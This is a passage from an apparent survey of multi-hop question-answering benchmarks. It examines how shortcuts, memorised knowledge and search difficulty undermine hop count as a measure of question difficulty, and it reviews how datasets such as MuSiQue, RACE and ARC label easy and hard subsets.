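HotpotQA had found six questions that needed only one paragraph in its own sample of 100, close to the eight here. The 61 questions with weak distractors or redundant clues do have two parts, so someone who reads only the question would label them two-hop.

Min and colleagues tried to strengthen weak distractors by taking 50 candidate paragraphs for each question and keeping the eight that their single-paragraph system rated most likely to contain the answer. The system's score fell from 67 to 47, but it recovered to 60 when they retrained the system with distractors chosen in the same way. Most of the fall therefore came from unfamiliar distractors, and the questions had not become much more dependent on two steps. Adding many more distractors did not solve the problem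 either, as the single-paragraph system still scored 53 with 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two that the question was written for.

Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. Min and colleagues sorted them by rule and classed 45% as needing both paragraphs. The single-paragraph system scored 54 on these, which is near chance because most such questions offer two options. It scored 71 on the 17% that needed only one paragraph.

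Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested whether models could pick a sentence containing the answer when they scored each sentence without seeing the others. The better model succeeded on 57% of HotpotQA questions, against 5% for random choice. One question asks where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words. The 57% probably overstates the share of questions that a model reading one sentence at a time could answer, because a model that finds the right sentence may still have to choose between several plausible answers in it.

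The answer format can provide another shortcut. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that also read the paragraphs. Many options were probably of the wrong type, such as a place when the question asked for a person.

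### Did the systems take the shortcut?

A system that cannot combine paragraphs shows that shortcuts exist, but not how far other systems rely on them. To measure this, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test that works on any system. DiRe is short for disconnected reasoning, which means combining separate findings from different paragraphs without using one to look for another. For a question that needs two paragraphs, the test has three steps:

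1. Remove one of the needed paragraphs, and record the system's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the other, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep the more confident answer.

If that answer is correct, the system did not need the two paragraphs together. When a question needs n paragraphs, there are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide them into two groups, or three for three paragraphs and seven for four. A correct answer is attributed to disconnected reasoning if any of these divisions yields it.

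Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet, a large language model of the time, on HotpotQA and applied the test to it. XLNet scored 71.9, but only 17.5 of those points came from questions it could not also answer in the disconnected way. A much simpler neural network earned about as many points from such questions. On a stricter measure, which also required systems to identify the needed paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the simpler network. Only 3 of those points came from connecting facts, so most of the apparent progress was in using shortcuts.

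The figure of 17.5 needs careful reading because the test measures how much of the score requires connecting facts, not how often the system connects them. XLNet may have connected the paragraphs when it had both, even if it could answer without one. The researchers acknowledge that the test also penalises a system that already knows the content of the missing paragraph and reasons correctly from it. This was a minor concern in 2020.

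Another approach is to ask a system each step separately. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) used a program to split 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions each, and people checked and corrected the results. The researchers then gave three leading systems both the full questions and the sub-questions. Each system failed at least one sub-question for 50% to 60% of the full questions it answered correctly.

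One question asked in what year the band Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. A system correctly answered 1999, but when asked only for the film, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by matching the band's name.

The 50% to 60% failure rate overestimates how often systems take shortcuts. It counts only exact matches as correct, so "the company Mondelez International" is marked wrong if the expected answer is "Mondelez International, Inc." With the looser matching that Tang and colleagues also report, the failure rate is 38% to 49%. Some of the remaining failures don't fit the shortcut explanation either. A system that skipped to the last step should get the last sub-question right, since the full question has the same answer. Yet the DFGN system missed the last sub-question in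 30% of the cases where it had answered the full question correctly, which suggests that it was sensitive to wording. In each system, 30% to 33% of the correct answers to full questions fit the pattern that a shortcut would produce, with the first sub-question wrong and the last one right.

### Filtering shortcuts out of MuSiQue

The researchers behind DiRe went on to build MuSiQue, and tried to remove shortcuts while composing the questions. Their requirement, the MuSiQue condition, has two parts, which they check with a strong trained model:

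- For every step that relies on an earlier answer, the model must fail the step when that earlier answer is blanked out, even with the paragraphs in front of it.
- For every step, the model must fail when it gets no paragraphs at all.

With the name blanked out, the second step of the Vonnegut question is to identify the satirical novel an unnamed person is best known for. If a model finds the novel anyway, the question fails the condition and is excluded.

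Trivedi and colleagues applied the condition to pairs of single-hop questions, using several copies of Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. They tested each question on copies that had not seen it in training. For the first question of a pair, the head, they gave the models no paragraphs and kept the question only if the average word overlap between the models' answers and the correct one was below 0.5. For the second question, the tail, they blanked out its link to the head and supplied the right paragraph along with nine distractors. They kept a tail if the average overlap was at most 0.25, or if it was at most 0.75 and the models did not always identify the right paragraph. They set these thresholds by looking at sample answers, and acknowledge that stricter ones would give fewer shortcuts but a smaller dataset.

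The filters kept 74.5% of the heads (first steps) but only 26.5% of the tails (second steps), because models could often answer the rejected tails without the first step. This is not surprising, since the tails were written as standalone single-hop questions, but it shows that joining two questions with a shared name is a poor way to make the second depend on the first.

The builders also drew the distractors from the same pool as the needed paragraphs, so that a system could not tell them apart by style. They made sure that no single-hop question, answer or paragraph in the training set appeared in the test set. When they divided the data at random instead, a single-paragraph system scored 85 rather than 32, presumably because it had memorized many of the parts.

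The builders then gave restricted systems the same amount of training data from each of three datasets and compared their F1 scores:

| What the system could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph at a time | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The paragraphs, without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question, without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| All paragraphs, but only disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

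Ho and colleagues tested a single-hop model on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It scored 8.7 points lower than on HotpotQA, which they took as evidence that many of their questions need several steps. But a system that never saw the question got half the available marks, probably because questions generated from templates have predictable answers. MuSiQue is much better protected against such shortcuts. It is also harder for systems that can combine paragraphs, the best of which scored 49.8, compared with 78.0 for people.

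For a stricter version of the dataset, the builders added an unanswerable version of each question by choosing one of its steps at random and leaving out every paragraph that contained the answer to that step. A system has to say which of the two versions is answerable, and scores zero on the pair if it gets either wrong. Under this rule, the single-paragraph system fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on the test set, while the best system that could combine paragraphs fell from 52.3 to 34.8. In a sample of 50 items, one of the researchers agreed with the answerable or unanswerable label 45 times, so up to a tenth of the labels may be wrong.

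The filter removes only the shortcuts that its own models can find. When the builders repeated the filtering on the finished validation set, with models trained on the finished training set, 21% of the tails failed. They also worried that filtering with transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, might have made the questions hard only for transformers. An older type of network scored just 13.6, so that worry seems unfounded. But their check could not cover later transformers with far more knowledge.

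### Recalling the answer from training

The second part of the MuSiQue condition requires a model to fail without the paragraphs. In 2021, a model given only the question scored 4.6. *Hi-Q* (2026), which proposes an evidence search method for multi-hop questions, includes the same check with newer models. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions without any documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 and GPT-5 scored 37.6. GPT-5 therefore scored higher from memory than the 2021 single-paragraph system did with the text.

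HotpotQA is even easier to answer from memory. GPT-4o-mini scored 39.7 on it without documents, and *GRASP* (2026) found that Google's Gemini, also without documents, did surprisingly well on HotpotQA but much worse on MuSiQue.

A model can skip a step without recalling the whole answer. In the *Hi-Q* experiments, GPT-5 often filled in a bridge entity that its searches had never found. If a model already knows that Billy Giles died in Belfast, a three-hop question about the currency there becomes a two-hop question at most. The same question may therefore take two models different numbers of steps, depending on what each learned in training.

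A model can answer correctly without knowing any of the linked facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then which country hosted the Games that year. But her name and "United States" probably occur together in many training texts, and a model may produce the country from that association alone. The paper recommends excluding questions with such associations, and those that a model can guess without knowing whom the question is about.

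The simplest check is to ask each question with and without its documents. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HopWeaver*, did this for questions that a language model had written from pairs of Wikipedia articles, with 100 questions of each type. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Model | Bridge, question only | Bridge, with documents | Comparison, question only | Comparison, with documents |
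|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 51 | 69 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 50 | 47 | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 45 | 49 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 47 | 50 | 62 |

Shen and colleagues conclude from the improvement that the questions require the documents, but this holds for only part of the set. If GPT-4o, when given the documents, still correctly answered every question it could answer from memory, 29 of its 51 correct bridge answers did not depend on them. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figure would be 10 of 47. The set therefore tests reading fairly well for the small model and less well for the large one. On comparison questions, guessing between two options would give about 50%, so scores near that level are not evidence of recall.

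Shen and colleagues also had five language models judge whether questions draw on several documents. The models said yes for 92.8% of HotpotQA's bridge questions, whereas Min and colleagues had found that only 27% needed both steps. The models were asked whether a question involves several documents, not whether a reader could answer it without one of them, so automatic judgements of this kind can't rule out shortcuts.

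Invented names can help separate what a model recalls from what it reads. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of documents with the same facts and sentences. One set has real names, and the other consistently replaces them with invented ones, so Toronto becomes Metrovale and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs of matching questions with two to four steps. Without documents, models scored about 20 on the questions with real names and about 0 on those with invented names.

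Recall seems to inflate scores mainly when a system has to find its own evidence. When models had to search for documents once before answering, the advantage of real names grew slightly, by 4 points for GPT-5-mini. When Gu and colleagues gave models ten documents that included all the needed ones, the advantage vanished, and some models did better with invented names. Renaming does not remove shortcuts within the text, though. Even if Vonnegut had an invented name, the paragraphs would still describe only one person as best known for a satirical novel.

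### Questions that do not spell out the route

The wording of a multi-hop question usually reveals which steps to take. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) gives the example "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" A system needs to look up the brother, the stepmother and the husband in order, but does not have to work out which facts would help. The paper's benchmark, WebDetective, uses the question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" instead.

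With an ordinary encyclopedia, the shorter question would usually take one step, since an article about Cornes is likely to name his father. So the builders gave systems an altered copy of Wikipedia. They removed the direct link between the subject and the answer, and masked names so that systems could identify each person or thing on the route only from the page before it. The shortest route goes from Kane Cornes to his brother Chad, to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and to her husband Graham. This route still requires assuming that the two brothers have the same father, which is likely but not established by the facts on the route.

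Every question also had to pass three tests with a large language model, Qwen3-235B. The model had to fail without any evidence, answer correctly with all of it, and fail whenever one piece was missing. The last test directly checks that the whole question needs every step, while MuSiQue's filters check only pairs of steps. After a further human check, 200 questions remained, each with two to four hops.

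The best of 25 models, o3-Pro, answered 56% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 50.5%. Missing evidence explains only some of the errors. GPT-5 had all the facts it needed for 79% of the questions, from pages it had visited or from memory, but still got many of them wrong.

*Demystifying Deep Search* accepts recall as legitimate and credits a model that reaches the right answer in fewer steps by combining search with what it already knows. This is sensible for evaluating a search assistant, but a four-hop label then gives only the length of the shortest route through the altered encyclopedia, and a model may have taken just two of those steps. The paper also used a single model, Qwen3-235B, to test whether questions could be answered from memory, so a question that it could not answer unaided in 2025 may be simple recall for a model with more knowledge.

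## How well the number of steps predicts accuracy

Shortcuts and recall make hop count an unreliable guide to the difficulty of any single question, but it might still predict average accuracy well enough to sort a test set roughly by difficulty. In recent experiments, accuracy usually falls as hops increase, but often by much less than the p^k formula implies, and other features of the questions can matter just as much.

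### Accuracy by hop count on MuSiQue

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can learn harder tasks from their own answers to easier ones. As a baseline, they briefly trained three sizes of the open-weight language model Qwen3.5 on single-hop questions, then tested them on MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions. Each model answered in two ways. In the direct method, it read the question and the paragraphs and answered at once. In the other, it answered MuSiQue's own sub-questions in order, with each answer filled into the next.

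The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. The last two columns show p^k for three and four hops, with p calculated from the two-hop result.

| Model and method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | p^k, three hops | p^k, four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, direct | 22.4 | 24.0 | 21.4 | 10.6 | 5.0 |
| 4B, direct | 34.0 | 32.7 | 31.8 | 19.8 | 11.6 |
| 9B, direct | 43.1 | 39.2 | 38.3 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
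| 2B, sub-questions | 50.5 | 48.9 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 25.5 |
| 4B, sub-questions | 60.5 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 47.1 | 36.6 |
| 9B, sub-questions | 63.4 | 55.7 | 43.9 | 50.5 | 40.2 |

With the direct method, hop count barely predicts accuracy. Two extra hops lower accuracy by at most five points, while the largest model is 15 to 21 points ahead of the smallest at every hop count. With sub-questions, four-hop accuracy is 14 to 20 points below two-hop accuracy, and for the 9B model it is within four points of the formula's prediction. So step count predicts accuracy much better when the system works through the intended steps, but benchmark users rarely supply those steps.

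Shin and colleagues also recorded which steps went wrong when the models worked through the sub-questions of their training questions. On four-hop questions, the 9B model got 13% of its first answers wrong, 25% of its second, 28% of its third and 39% of its final answers. If these errors were independent, the model would get every step right on 28% of the questions, but it did so on 34%. The predicted and actual shares were 55% and 56% for two-hop questions, and 43% and 48% for three-hop questions. Multiplying the success rates of the steps therefore gives a fairly good estimate of how often the model gets every step right.

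The number of steps poorly predicts how often the final answer is right. The share of correct final answers rose slightly with the number of hops, from 65% for two hops to 67% for three and 70% for four. This may be because the researchers trained the model further between the two-, three- and four-hop questions. More than half of the correct four-hop answers came with at least one step that differed from the expected answer, though some of these differences are only in wording, because the researchers accepted just one form of each step's answer.

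### Steps and search difficulty in GRADE

MuSiQue's test format supplies the paragraphs, but many systems in practical use have to find them first. These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component picks passages from a document collection and a language model answers from them. In *GRADE*, Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025) tried to separate the difficulty of the search from that of the reasoning.

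The questions came from news articles published from July 2024 onwards, after the training data of the tested models ended, so that the models could not recall the answers. Language models extracted facts from the articles and linked them into a graph, and each question followed a path of two to five links. About 200 questions for each path length remained after validation. The RAG system retrieved the ten passages most similar to the question, and another language model judged the answers.

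The measure of search difficulty starts from a similarity score between the question and each passage needed to answer it:

D = 1 − (the lowest of these similarities).

If a question needs three passages with similarities of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, its search difficulty is 0.60, which is one minus the lowest similarity. The measure uses the lowest one because missing a single passage can prevent the model from reaching the answer.

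Lee and colleagues then sorted the questions into a grid with a row for each number of hops, from two to five, and a column for each of four bands of search difficulty. Each cell holds the error rate for its questions. The questions in a row all have the same number of hops, so comparing cells across a row shows the effect of search difficulty.

Average accuracy fell from 68% at two hops to 48% at five on sports news, and from 58% to 49% on health news. With p estimated from the two-hop results, the formula gives 38% and 26% at five hops, so accuracy again fell much less than predicted. Switching from sports to health news lowered two-hop accuracy by ten points, about as much as the nine-point drop from adding three hops on health news.

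To measure the effect of search difficulty, the researchers calculated its correlation with accuracy at each hop count:

| Hops | Sports, o1-mini | Sports, GPT-4o | Sports, GPT-4o mini | Health, o1-mini | Health, GPT-4o | Health, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
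| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The paper prints these correlations as positive, but its text says that accuracy falls as search difficulty rises, so they are best read as the strength of a downward trend. They are high, but each is calculated from only four numbers, the average accuracies of the four bands. With four points, a correlation has to reach about 0.95 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only six of the 24 do. The agreement in direction across all 24 is more persuasive, although the three models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent.

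Error rates rise most clearly along the diagonal of the grid, from two hops with easy searches to five hops with hard ones. For o1-mini, the rate goes from 24% to 57% on sports news and from 22% to 64% on health news. Because the number of hops and the search difficulty both increase along the diagonal, this trend cannot show how much each contributes. Away from the diagonal, error rates do not always rise with either feature.

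The two features are also not independent. Questions with more hops usually need more passages, and the lowest similarity among five passages tends to be lower than the lowest among two. Longer questions also depend more often on matching the different names that articles use for the same thing, such as "USA" and "United States", which the researchers did with a language model. On health news, 51% of two-hop questions depended on such a match, compared with 74% of five-hop questions. On sports news, the share rose from 20% to 37%. Some of the extra difficulty of longer questions may therefore come from recognizing that two names refer to the same thing.

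### MHTS: hops and similarity in one score

An earlier paper from the same team combined hops and similarity into one number. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *MHTS*, define the difficulty of a question as

D = h − λs,

where h is the number of pieces of evidence in the answer, s is the average similarity between the question and the passages that support it, and λ is a weight, set to 1. Suppose an answer combines three pieces of evidence, and the similarities are 0.62, 0.50 and 0.44. Then s is 0.52 and D = 3 − 0.52 = 2.48. If the passages were less like the question, with an average similarity of 0.30, D would be 2.70.

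Similarities of this kind normally lie between 0 and 1, so with λ = 1 a two-hop question scores between 1 and 2 and a three-hop question between 2 and 3. The score can therefore rank questions with the same number of hops, but it cannot place a hard two-hop question above an easy three-hop one. The results from MuSiQue and GRADE suggest that a useful scale would need to do that.

The researchers tested the score on questions generated from Charles Dickens's novel *David Copperfield*. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred their reference answer to a RAG system's answer, rather than measuring accuracy. This win rate correlated at 0.93 with the number of hops and 0.99 with D. The researchers conclude that D is the more reliable measure because the win rate rose steadily with D but dipped at some hop counts.

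That comparison favours D, because each D group had 90 questions, while the five-hop group had 41 and the six-hop group had nine. The dips could be due to small samples. The win rate is also an indirect measure of difficulty. The reference answers drew on up to six passages, including the right ones, while the RAG system had three. GPT-4o judged the answers partly on comprehensiveness, which probably favours the reference answer more when there is more evidence to include.

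### Two-hop questions of very different difficulty

Comparing questions with the same number of hops shows more directly what the count leaves out. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (Permadi, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-MoCQA, a set of 15,590 two-hop questions in English and Indonesian about Indonesian customs. Each started as a single-hop question about one province, and a language model then replaced the province's name with a clue. In a question about the cloth a woman buys for her daughter-in-law, for example, "North Sumatra" became the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance. The test-taker names the province and then chooses one of three answers.

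Three Indonesian graduates answered the questions without looking anything up. They named the right province 95.1% of the time but got the whole question right only 70.0% of the time. If they needed the province to find the answer, their success rate on the second step was about 74%. Assuming the two steps were equally hard would give a success rate of 84% for each, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

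GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern. They named the province more than 96% of the time, but their accuracy on both steps together was 18 to 23 points lower. So the extra hop added little difficulty for people or for these models. It also added little for Merak-7B and SeaLLM-7B, two much weaker models trained on Indonesian text, which scored about 53% on the original single-hop questions and about 51% on the two-hop versions in Indonesian.

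The obscurity of the subject made much more difference. On questions about Bali, West Java and Central Java, which most Indonesians know well, people scored 84% and the three leading models 86%. On provinces far from the economic and political centres, such as Papua and Aceh, people scored 65% and the models 77%. All of these questions have two hops, but accuracy on the remote provinces was 19 points lower for people and nine points lower for the models.

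Some two-hop questions are hard because the right documents are hard to find. Samadi and Rafiei (2023), in *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions*, tried to predict this difficulty for HotpotQA from the question alone, when a system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Their method estimates the chance of finding a document from the rarity of the names in the question. If a name appears in n documents, the method puts the chance of picking the right one at 1/n. For a comparison question, it multiplies the chances for the two names. For a bridge question, the name that leads to the second document is missing from the question, so the method uses a constant for the second step.

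One question asks which opened first, Toppers Pizza or America's Incredible Pizza Company. The method gives chances of 0.33 and 1, which makes the question look easy. But GoldEn, one of the search systems tested, failed to find the article on the second company because it searched only for the word "Pizza". The method therefore misses difficulty that comes from how a particular system searches.

Samadi and Rafiei sorted HotpotQA's development questions by this estimate. Three search systems found both documents less often for the quarter of questions that looked hardest than for the half that looked easiest, with drops of 10% to 16%. The estimate was only weakly correlated with search performance on bridge questions, at 0.23 for one system and 0.29 for another. Still, step count cannot predict any of this variation, because HotpotQA presents all these questions as two-hop. Step count also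 cannot explain why HotpotQA labels some questions medium and others hard, because the two groups contain nearly the same share of multi-hop questions.

### Models that take more or fewer steps than intended

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so researchers can compare the steps a model writes with the intended steps. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison by hand for six models on questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It counts one hop each time a model draws on a new document, however much the model takes from it.

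They then compared the model's path with the intended one and sorted the responses into seven categories. Suppose the question is when the singer of Radiohead was born, and the intended path runs from the band's article to the singer's:

- A model that uses both articles correctly has the right number of hops, all correct. If it picks the wrong band member, it has the right number of hops, but not all of them are correct.
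- A model that stops after the band's article has taken too few hops. A separate category covers short paths that also contain mistakes.
- A model that reads about one of the band's albums on the way has taken an extra hop early. If it finds the date of birth and then reads about the album, the extra hop is trailing.
- A model that looks for the year the band was formed has misread the question.

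For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, the share of fully correct paths fell from 53% at two hops to 16% at three and 9% at four. The formula predicts a smaller drop from the same starting point, to 39% and 28%. A 70-billion-parameter model of the same family was much more stable.

At four hops, the main error for several models was an extra hop early in the path. It occurred in 73% of responses from a small Qwen model and 45% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These percentages and the 9% above match 8, 5 and 1 out of 11, so the four-hop results may rest on as few as 11 questions per model. The results show that models make this error on long paths, but 11 questions would be too few to establish how accuracy changes with the number of hops.

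The type of question also mattered more than the number of documents. Every model followed a fully correct path on 94% to 100% of bridge-comparison questions, which need four documents. On ordinary comparison questions, which need two, the figure was only 50% to 68%, mostly because models took unnecessary hops. (The four-hop group above evidently leaves out the bridge-comparison questions, since the small model did so badly on it.)

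A model can take extra hops and still answer correctly. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 had very high answer accuracy but followed the intended path much less often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes skipped a hop on comparison questions and still answered correctly. A question's hop label therefore describes one route to the answer, and the accuracy for that label averages over models that took routes of different lengths.

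### Generated items with a set number of steps

Programs that generate test items can add steps while holding most other features constant. *The NCRI domains* describes a set of tasks generated this way, which measure how much reasoning a language model can do without writing it down. The builders grouped each task's items by expected difficulty and fitted a Rasch model, the simplest kind of IRT model, which gives each group one difficulty value, with higher values for harder items.

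In the "chain" task, the model receives a starting number and a list of instructions, and reports the final number. For example, starting with 20 and halving it twice gives 5. Harder versions contain conditional steps, such as "if it is even, halve it; if it is odd, add 5". The table compares this task with three others.

| Task | What changes | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of dependent steps | 2–3 steps; 6–8 steps; 12 steps | 0.34; 4.83; 5.33 |
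| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 1–2 operations; 8–12; 16; 26 | −3.32; 3.68; 2.84; 3.21 |
| Tracking changes to a bakery order | Five changes in both groups, but the harder group uses phrases like "the item right after the bagel" | −0.47; 1.42 |
| Finding the most common result in a list of sums | 6–10 sums; 16–24; 36; 64 | −0.26; 0.80; 3.03; 3.76 |

The chain task comes closest to a difficulty scale based on steps. More steps always make it harder, but by uneven amounts. Going from 2–3 steps to 6–8 raises the difficulty by 4.49, while going from 6–8 to 12 raises it by only 0.50. One reason may be that the final number always lies between 1 and 20, so a model can guess it, or make a mistake partway and still get the right answer.

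The number of operations predicts accuracy less well for arithmetic, where expressions with 16 operations were easier than those with 8 to 12. Some operations require more work than others. One 16-operation expression divides 1 by 26 and rounds down to get 0, then multiplies that 0 by −61, which takes no effort. Shin and colleagues make a similar point about addition, where a short sum with many carries may be harder than a longer one with few. The groups also have only 12 to 20 items each, and only the 35 strongest models attempted the two longest kinds of expression, so the differences among the longer expressions may not be reliable.

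The other two tasks become harder without the chain of steps getting longer. In the bakery task, the number of changes stays at five and only the way of referring to an item varies. In the list task, the model has more text to read, but no sum depends on another. Difficulty also depends on the amount of work within each step. In a task that involves predicting a short program's output, programs that execute two elaborate steps had a difficulty of 1.90, compared with 0.60 for programs like one that repeats a simple calculation five times.

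Generated items can also contain shortcuts. In one task, the model gets a list of statements giving distances between markers on a trail and must correct the wrong one. The builders found that checking three statements at a time solves a growing share of the items as the list gets longer. Longer lists were still harder for the models, but they did not always require a longer chain of reasoning.

The p^k formula is almost exact in an experiment by Shin and colleagues. They joined two small mazes with a corridor and had a model solve each maze separately, so the full route was right only if both parts were. A model that failed 21.4% of the single mazes got 38.1% of the joined routes wrong, and the formula gives 1 − 0.786² = 38.2%. They repeated this at seven stages of training, with failure rates on single mazes from 0.6% to 76.3%, and each result was within half a percentage point of the formula's.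 The formula's three assumptions hold here: the mazes are equally hard on average, an error in one does not affect the other, and the goal cannot be reached without solving both.

A test builder can come close to these conditions by generating items that repeat one operation, keeping the amount of text and the range of answers constant, and checking that no shorter method works. The number of steps then ranks items by difficulty for that operation, although only measured results can show how much harder each level is than the last. Natural questions rarely meet the conditions, because each added step brings in another fact, document and name, any of which may be easy or obscure. Choosing natural questions with more steps therefore does not reliably produce a harder set.

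## How test sets are divided into easy and hard subsets

Many benchmark builders label some of their existing questions as harder than the rest instead of writing harder ones. A difficulty subset takes little work to create, and it lets users report two scores instead of one. The meaning of the two scores depends on the labelling rule. Builders have based the labels on the school level of the exam a question came from, whether a simple system failed the question, whether a system can answer it from only part of the item, or the reading level of a passage that editors have simplified.

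### School level: RACE

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected 97,687 multiple-choice questions about 27,933 passages from English exams that Chinese teachers wrote for their students. It uses the type of school as the difficulty label. Middle schools, for ages 12 to 15, supplied 28,293 questions, and high schools, for ages 15 to 18, supplied 69,394.

In RACE, passages average 353 words in the high-school subset and 231 in the middle-school subset. Crowd workers sorted 500 of the questions by the reasoning they require. They put 29.4% of the middle-school questions and 11.3% of the high-school ones in the simplest category, in which the question matches part of the passage word for word.

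Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, later tested people and a stronger model, RoBERTa Large, on the same two levels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from both papers:

| Test-taker | Middle school | High school | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching program, 2017 | 37.3 | 30.4 | 6.9 |
| Stanford Attentive Reader, 2017 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 1.2 |
| Gated-Attention Reader, 2017 | 43.7 | 44.2 | −0.5 |
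| RoBERTa Large, 2020 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 5.3 |
| Crowd workers, 2017 | 85.1 | 69.4 | 15.7 |
| Crowd workers, 2020 | 85.8 | 70.3 | 15.5 |
| Students in a laboratory, 2020 | 90.7 | 82.2 | 8.5 |

The two neural systems of 2017 scored about the same on the middle-school and high-school questions, while crowd workers did much worse on the high-school ones. Some of the crowd workers' gap comes from faulty questions. Berzak and colleagues asked three crowd workers whether each question had exactly one correct answer. All three said no for 8.0% of the middle-school questions and 22.5% of the high-school ones. The researchers estimated from these judgements that a careful reader could expect to score at most 94.7% on the middle-school questions and 86.4% on the high-school ones.

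Those two ceilings differ by 8.3 points, close to the 8.5-point gap in the laboratory. Faulty questions could therefore explain nearly all of the laboratory gap and about half of the crowd workers' gap. However, the laboratory figures come from only about 108 answers per level, and some judges may have rejected good questions because they found them too hard to follow. Lai and colleagues checked the questions themselves and considered 95.4% of the middle-school questions and 94.2% of the high-school ones valid.

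Questions for the same school level also vary widely in difficulty. *EMBRACE* (Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye, 2023) scored high-school test questions on nine features, including how abstract the requested information is, how much inference the reader needs to match the question and the answer to the text, and how tempting the wrong options are. A question that asks for a person's name, matches the text word for word and has no tempting wrong options would get the minimum score, 2.5. A question about the main idea scores 4 for abstractness. If it also needs simple inferences for both the question and the answer (3), draws on two paragraphs (1) and has a wrong option that is plausible from general knowledge (5), its total is 13.

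That is the median of the 1,181 questions they scored, which ranged from 5 to 22 with a mean of 13.09. The scores measure complexity, not difficulty, and cover only one school level. They show that the high-school label groups very different questions, but not how far the two levels overlap. The evidence for overlap comes from Lai and colleagues' sample, in which 22.6% of middle-school questions required the reader to combine several sentences, while 11.3% of high-school questions required only word matching.

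Zyrianova and colleagues also found that only 200 of the 3,424 questions about the content of a passage had no fault in the text, question or options. A total of 2,098 had a severe fault, such as a misspelling, a scanning error or two overlapping options.

### Failure of simple programs: ARC

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, divided 7,787 school science questions with two simple programs:

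- The first program searched a huge collection of web text for a sentence resembling the question together with each answer option, and chose the option with the best match.
- The second chose the option whose words most often appear near the question's words. It measured this by pointwise mutual information, log[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))], where p(x, y) is the probability that two expressions occur within ten words of each other, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated.

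The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is in the Easy Set because many web sentences state that barometers measure pressure. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is in the Challenge Set. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the collection is worded that way, and "mineral" appears more often near the wrong option "hardness".

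Luck also affects the labels. If both programs guess randomly and independently on a four-option question, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44. Nearly half of such questions would therefore land in the Easy Set.

Whether a question is in the Challenge Set or the Easy Set has little to do with its school grade. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set, and the shares of other grades are also fairly similar.

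Whether a question is labelled Easy or Challenge depends partly on the text that the first program searched. When Clark and colleagues ran the same program on the same questions but had it search a different collection, of 14 million science sentences, its score on the Challenge Set rose from about 1% to 20%, and its score on the Easy Set fell from 74% to 63%.

Many Challenge questions were hard because the search failed to find relevant knowledge that was in the science collection. One question is what happens to a rocket's mass and weight once it escapes Earth's gravity. The collection doesn't mention that rocket, but it does include the fact that on the Moon a person's weight would change and their mass would not. From a sample, Clark and colleagues estimated that the collection mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge questions. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018),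 in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, likewise found that simple searches return irrelevant sentences even though the collection often contains enough to answer the question.

### How the ARC labels have aged

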